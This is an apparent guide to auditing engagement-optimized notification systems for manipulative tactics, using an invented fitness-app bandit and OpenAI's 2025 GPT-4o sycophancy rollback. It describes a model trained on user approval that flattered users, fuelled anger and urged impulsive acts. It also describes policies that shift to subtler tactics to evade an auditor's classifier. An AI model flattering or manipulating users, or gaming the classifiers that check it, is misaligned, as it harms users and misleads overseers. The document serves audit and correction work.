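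These replies do not rule out pressure that people have chosen and that helps them. Allcott and Kessler estimate that better targeting of the energy reports would double the welfare gains. But a response-rate objective targets the people most likely to react, and they may include the people the message hurts most. A company that defends its pressing messages could retrain the policy on completed workouts and later endorsement, with a penalty for regret, and offer pressure only to users who asked for it. If the new policy still chose pressure for some of these users, and they did better than a random group sent gentle messages, that result would support the company's defence.

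## Reporting the finding, correcting the system and testing again

A company may accept that some of its messages use pressure but deny that its policy favours those messages or that they harm anyone. An audit should therefore give a separate verdict on each claim. Otherwise, weak evidence of harm could cast doubt on strong evidence about what the policy selects.

### Four grades of finding

| Grade | Claim | Evidence it needs |
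|---|---|---|
| Present | Recipients get messages that use the tactic | Sent messages that two coders labelled separately under the codebook |
| Favoured | The policy picks the tactic more often than random choice would | The selection share and random baseline, plus a probe showing that the tactic itself accounts for the gap |
| Aimed | The policy uses the tactic more on a susceptible group | A gap between groups that eligibility rules don't explain, a recipient probe that reproduces it, and separate evidence that the group is susceptible |
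| Harmful | Recipients are worse off than they would be with gentler messages | A randomized comparison, preferably over months, with more than one measure of loss |

An audit can establish a later grade without establishing the earlier ones. For example, a policy that shames everyone equally may harm people without targeting anyone.

A high response rate is not enough to show that people are susceptible. People who open high-pressure messages more often than others do may simply enjoy competition. The evidence for susceptibility is stronger if they are also more likely to regret responding or to unsubscribe.

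The auditor should also state what caused the tactic, because the remedy depends on the cause. If a manager's instruction produced the tactic, changing the reward may not remove it.

For the invented fitness app, a short finding might read:

> *Social pressure in workout reminders, October.* The auditors established that the reminders use social pressure. Two of the ten templates tell users that friends can see they haven't trained, and both coders labelled them as social pressure. The auditors also established that the policy favoured these two templates, which made up 46% of 1.5 million reminders, compared with 20% under random choice. Another feature they share, such as mentioning friends, may explain part of the gap. The auditors established the cause by running the training again. The templates' share was 44–48% when the policy learned from real opens and 18–22% when it learned from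 shuffled ones. They only partly established that the policy aimed pressure at a susceptible group. Lapsed users got pressure in 70% of their messages and active users in 30%, and changing only the days since the last workout raised the probability of pressure from 0.30 to 0.68, but the auditors have no evidence on whether lapsed users are more easily hurt. Harm is probable. In a randomized test with 100,000 sends of each kind, 0.25% of pressing messages and 0.10% of neutral ones led to an unsubscribe (the 95% interval for the gap is 0.11 to 0.19 percentage points). The test lasted a month and did not measure regret. It may understate the harm because it covered only people who had stayed, and the company had deleted the histories of 2,300 people who closed their accounts. The company also kept no copies of the policy from before June, so the auditors can't date the rise.

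### Reporting a clean result

"The audit found no exploitative tactics" claims too much, because it seems to cover tactics that nobody coded and people whose messages nobody read. A better statement gives the size of the search and what it could have detected:

Coders found no reminders that used shame among 1,663 drawn at random from October's log. If 0.2% of the reminders in the log had used shame, the coders would have had a 95% chance of recognizing at least one in a sample this size.

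The auditor should add which tactics, languages, groups and versions of the policy the search covered. "Not found" and "not tested" need different labels.

A report that finds no evidence of selection for a tactic should also state how large an excess the audit could have missed. Suppose a tactic appears in 21% of 2,000 sampled messages, against a baseline of 20%. The 95% interval runs from about 19% to 23%, so the auditor can rule out a large excess but not a small one. It helps to decide before sampling how large an excess would matter.

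Good results on other tests don't show that an exploitative tactic has been corrected. OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT did well in evaluations and live tests, but none of the pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, which soon led OpenAI to withdraw the update.

### The GPT-4o rollback

That update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT is a chatbot rather than a notification system, and users' approval was only one of several rewards. But OpenAI has explained in unusual detail how users' reactions helped produce a tactic the company didn't want.

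According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI released the model because people in the live test liked it, although some expert testers had said before launch that it felt slightly off. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users in the test were also more likely to return to this version daily. Users' reactions therefore influenced the result twice, first in training and then when staff chose which version to release. An auditor who examined only the training reward would have missed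 the second influence.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. The previous version was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but OpenAI didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding by going back further. A company that rolls back a policy should test the old version as carefully as a new one.

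OpenAI later changed the training to reduce sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main fast model. In early live tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

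OpenAI still had commercial reasons to reward engagement after the correction. Some users found GPT-5 colder, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Responsibility when nobody specified the tactic

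Nobody at the fitness app told the bandit to pressure lapsed users, but staff made the decisions that allowed it. They chose a reward that counted opens and ignored unsubscribes. They approved two templates that pressured users, let the bandit see how many days had passed since each user's last workout, and didn't check which messages it sent most. The auditor should record who made each decision and what the alternatives were. If an outside vendor runs the bandit while the app company supplies the templates and the goal, the two share responsibility according to what each controlled.

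A company can fairly say that it couldn't predict every message a trained system would favour. But if the system picks from a fixed pool of templates, the company only has to notice that some of them use pressure and that the reward doesn't penalise them. The exact tactic is harder to foresee when a language model writes the text. "Your mat is still rolled up" might surprise everyone, but the company could still have foreseen that training on opens might produce something like it, and arranged to look for it.

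OpenAI had more specific warnings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that a researcher identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021 and that Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told them that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." The testers' doubts were vaguer, and the decision to release looks easier in hindsight than it was. OpenAI nevertheless called it wrong and accepted responsibility for interpreting user feedback correctly.

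The auditor should record the date it delivers its findings to the company, because after that date the company can less easily claim that the problem was clear only in hindsight. Most of the legal tests described earlier don't require intent, but a company still deserves more blame for continuing if it knew about the problem.

### What the corrections cost

The simplest correction for the fitness app is to remove the two pressing templates. Its opening rate is now

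0.46 × 5.6% + 0.54 × 5.0% ≈ 5.28%,

and without them it would be 5.00%. On 1.5 million reminders a month, the app would lose 4,140 of its 79,140 openings, or about 5%. It would also avoid 1,035 unsubscribes a month, if the test's rates apply to all users.

Removal works only when there is a template to remove. A more general method puts the tactic into the training objective. Let r be 1 for an open and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 for a message that uses the tactic and 0 otherwise. A *penalized* objective is

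maximize E[r] − λE[c],

where E means the average over messages and λ is the price of using the tactic once. A *constrained* objective sets a limit τ on the tactic's selection share instead:

maximize E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ τ.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a constraint of this form in Safe RLHF, a method that trains language models with separate scores for helpfulness and harm. The standard approach in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) enforces such a constraint by adjusting the penalty weight λ during training. For a messaging policy, λ would rise while the tactic's share was above the limit and fall, though never below zero, while it was under. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead fixes λ and applies the penalty only to the excess over the limit, so the penalty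 does not push the policy to use the tactic less than the limit allows.

Both objectives use averages, which can leave the most affected people unprotected. Suppose pressure raises the opening rate by 0.8 percentage points among lapsed users and 0.3 among active ones, for an average of 0.6 points across the pressuring messages now sent. A penalty of 0.006 per pressuring message cancels that average gain. The policy would stop pressuring active users but would still gain by pressuring lapsed ones.

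| Correction | Pressing share of all messages | Pressing messages per lapsed user per month | Opening rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 14 | 5.28% |
| Penalty of 0.006 per pressing message | 28% | 14 | 5.22% |
| Limit of 20% on the overall share | 20% | 10 | 5.16% |
| Cap of two pressing messages per person per month | 20% | 2 | 5.08% |
| Removing both templates | 0% | 0 | 5.00% |

(The penalty row assumes that the policy keeps pressing lapsed users at the present rate, and the cap row that everyone gets the two messages allowed.)

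The overall limit and the personal cap produce the same selection share, but lapsed users get five times as many pressing messages under the overall limit. A company that uses a penalty or a limit should therefore set it separately for each group, and the auditor should check the result for each group.

Instagram already uses a softer kind of cap against repetition. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) explains that models trained on engagement could send people too many notifications about the same friend or feature. Instagram now multiplies each candidate's score by

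D = (1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × …,

where p is 1 if the notification resembles a recent one in some respect, such as its author, and w sets the size of the reduction. Meta reports significantly fewer daily notifications and a higher click-through rate. The fitness app could add "uses social pressure" as another respect. With w at 0.2, a pressing template's score would fall from 5.6% to 4.5% after a recent pressing message, and a neutral template would win. The policy could still press people whenever they hadn't had such a message recently.

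A *longer-term reward* can remove the incentive to use a tactic that wears people out. The system in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) combines predicted clicks with actual visits and a penalty for sending too much. Instagram had earlier begun targeting notifications by how much difference they would make instead of by predicted clicks (Meta, 2022). It sent substantially fewer notifications, and engagement did not decline.

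Retesting a corrected system is difficult because long-term effects take time to appear. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes a test in which Facebook sent some people only a few notifications. Their usage recovered gradually, and after a year they were using Facebook more than before the change. A company that stopped the test early would have concluded that fewer notifications reduced usage. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) offers a partial remedy, a method tested at Spotify on hundreds of millions of users that updates its estimate of a long-term outcome as early results come in.

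A longer-term measure of *use* can still reward the wrong thing. After the rollback, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. But the withdrawn version had also done well on a measure of whether users returned daily. Completed workouts and users' later endorsement would be safer goals for the fitness app.

*Human review of new winners* takes staff time but doesn't reduce openings. The app's operator could require someone to read any template, or any cluster of machine-written messages, whose share of sends doubles within a month. The reviewer also needs the power to stop those messages from being sent. OpenAI's testers lacked the power to stop a release in April 2025, and the company has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when live tests look good.

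### When another tactic takes its place

After a correction, the policy is still rewarded for any tactic that raises opens and that the audit doesn't code for. Suppose the fitness app removes the templates that pressure users, and a writer adds "Maya and Tom trained this morning. Your mat is still rolled up." If people open it 5.5% of the time, the policy will favour it over the neutral templates. The measured share of social pressure would be zero, but many lapsed users would still get messages that made them feel bad by comparison with their friends.

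The auditor can detect this from the opening rate, which they expect to fall to 5.00%. If it settles at 5.25% instead, something has replaced most of the lost openings. The replacement might be a better-written neutral reminder, so someone has to read the messages that now make up a larger share of those sent.

Carroll (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, compares this to whack-a-mole. The incentive to manipulate remains after each fix, so the behaviour can return in a form that is harder to detect. In the booking experiment, for example, the training filter led to subtler discouragement.

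ChatGPT may be a commercial example. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* for 16 March 2026 describe an update that reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrasing resembles the fear-of-missing-out replies from companion apps, and a test for flattery would probably miss it. But OpenAI doesn't say what caused the phrasing, so it may be unrelated to the earlier correction.

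Substitution is especially likely when a company trains the system against the auditor's own classifier. Suppose the classifier flags 95% of blatant guilt appeals but only 20% of indirect ones. Before the correction, 9% of messages use blatant guilt and 1% use indirect guilt. Afterwards, the figures are 1% and 7%:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that use guilt | 10% | 8% | −20% |
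| Messages that the classifier correctly flags | 8.75% | 2.35% | −73% |

The classifier is unchanged, but its sensitivity has fallen from 88% to 29% because the messages have changed. A similar problem could affect GPT-5's sycophancy results. OpenAI's description of them doesn't mention whether the test scores came from the same scoring method used in training. If they did, some of the improvement could come from the model learning to score well on that method.

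Outside tests are useful for this reason. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it couldn't detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found significant improvement in simulated crises, but the model still had trouble responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots. These tests covered related behaviour rather than sycophancy itself.

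### Testing again

The auditor should keep a *hidden classifier*, built from separately labelled messages, that the company never uses in training. The company shouldn't see the classifier's instructions or its scores for individual messages. It also shouldn't be able to submit 20 versions of the policy and release the one with the best score, because that would also optimize against the classifier, though more slowly than training on it.

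People then need to code a fresh random sample that mixes messages from before and after the correction, with the dates hidden. This gives a direct estimate of how common the tactic is and shows whether either classifier has become less sensitive. The sample should include enough messages to the groups that received the most pressure before the correction.

Testing a set of known hard cases is also useful, because it can show whether the correction works where the policy used to fail. For the fitness app, these might include long-lapsed users, broken streaks and messages sent late at night. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests for emotional reliance built around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The random sample would show how often people still receive the tactic.

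The search for unnamed tactics also has to start again. The auditor should compare the corrected system's messages with those from just before the correction, and with those from the model before any training on responses. A cluster that has grown since the correction is a possible substitute. If coders confirm that it is exploitative, the auditor should look for it in the older messages too.

Finally, the company should keep a permanent random *holdout* that gets gentle messages chosen at random. In the fitness app, a holdout of 5% of the 150,000 users would be 7,500 people. At ten messages a month, the original policy would lead about 1.7% of users to unsubscribe each month, compared with 1.0% in the holdout. The standard error of that gap is about 0.12 percentage points, so one month would be enough to detect it. If a substitute tactic raised the rate only from 1.0% to 1.2%, the gap would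 be less than two standard errors after one month but about four after six.

The company should add a random share of new users to the holdout each month, or the holdout will gradually come to represent only long-standing customers. It should also repeat the coding and the search whenever it changes the model, the reward or the message pool. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it proactively, but later concluded that no launch is "small".
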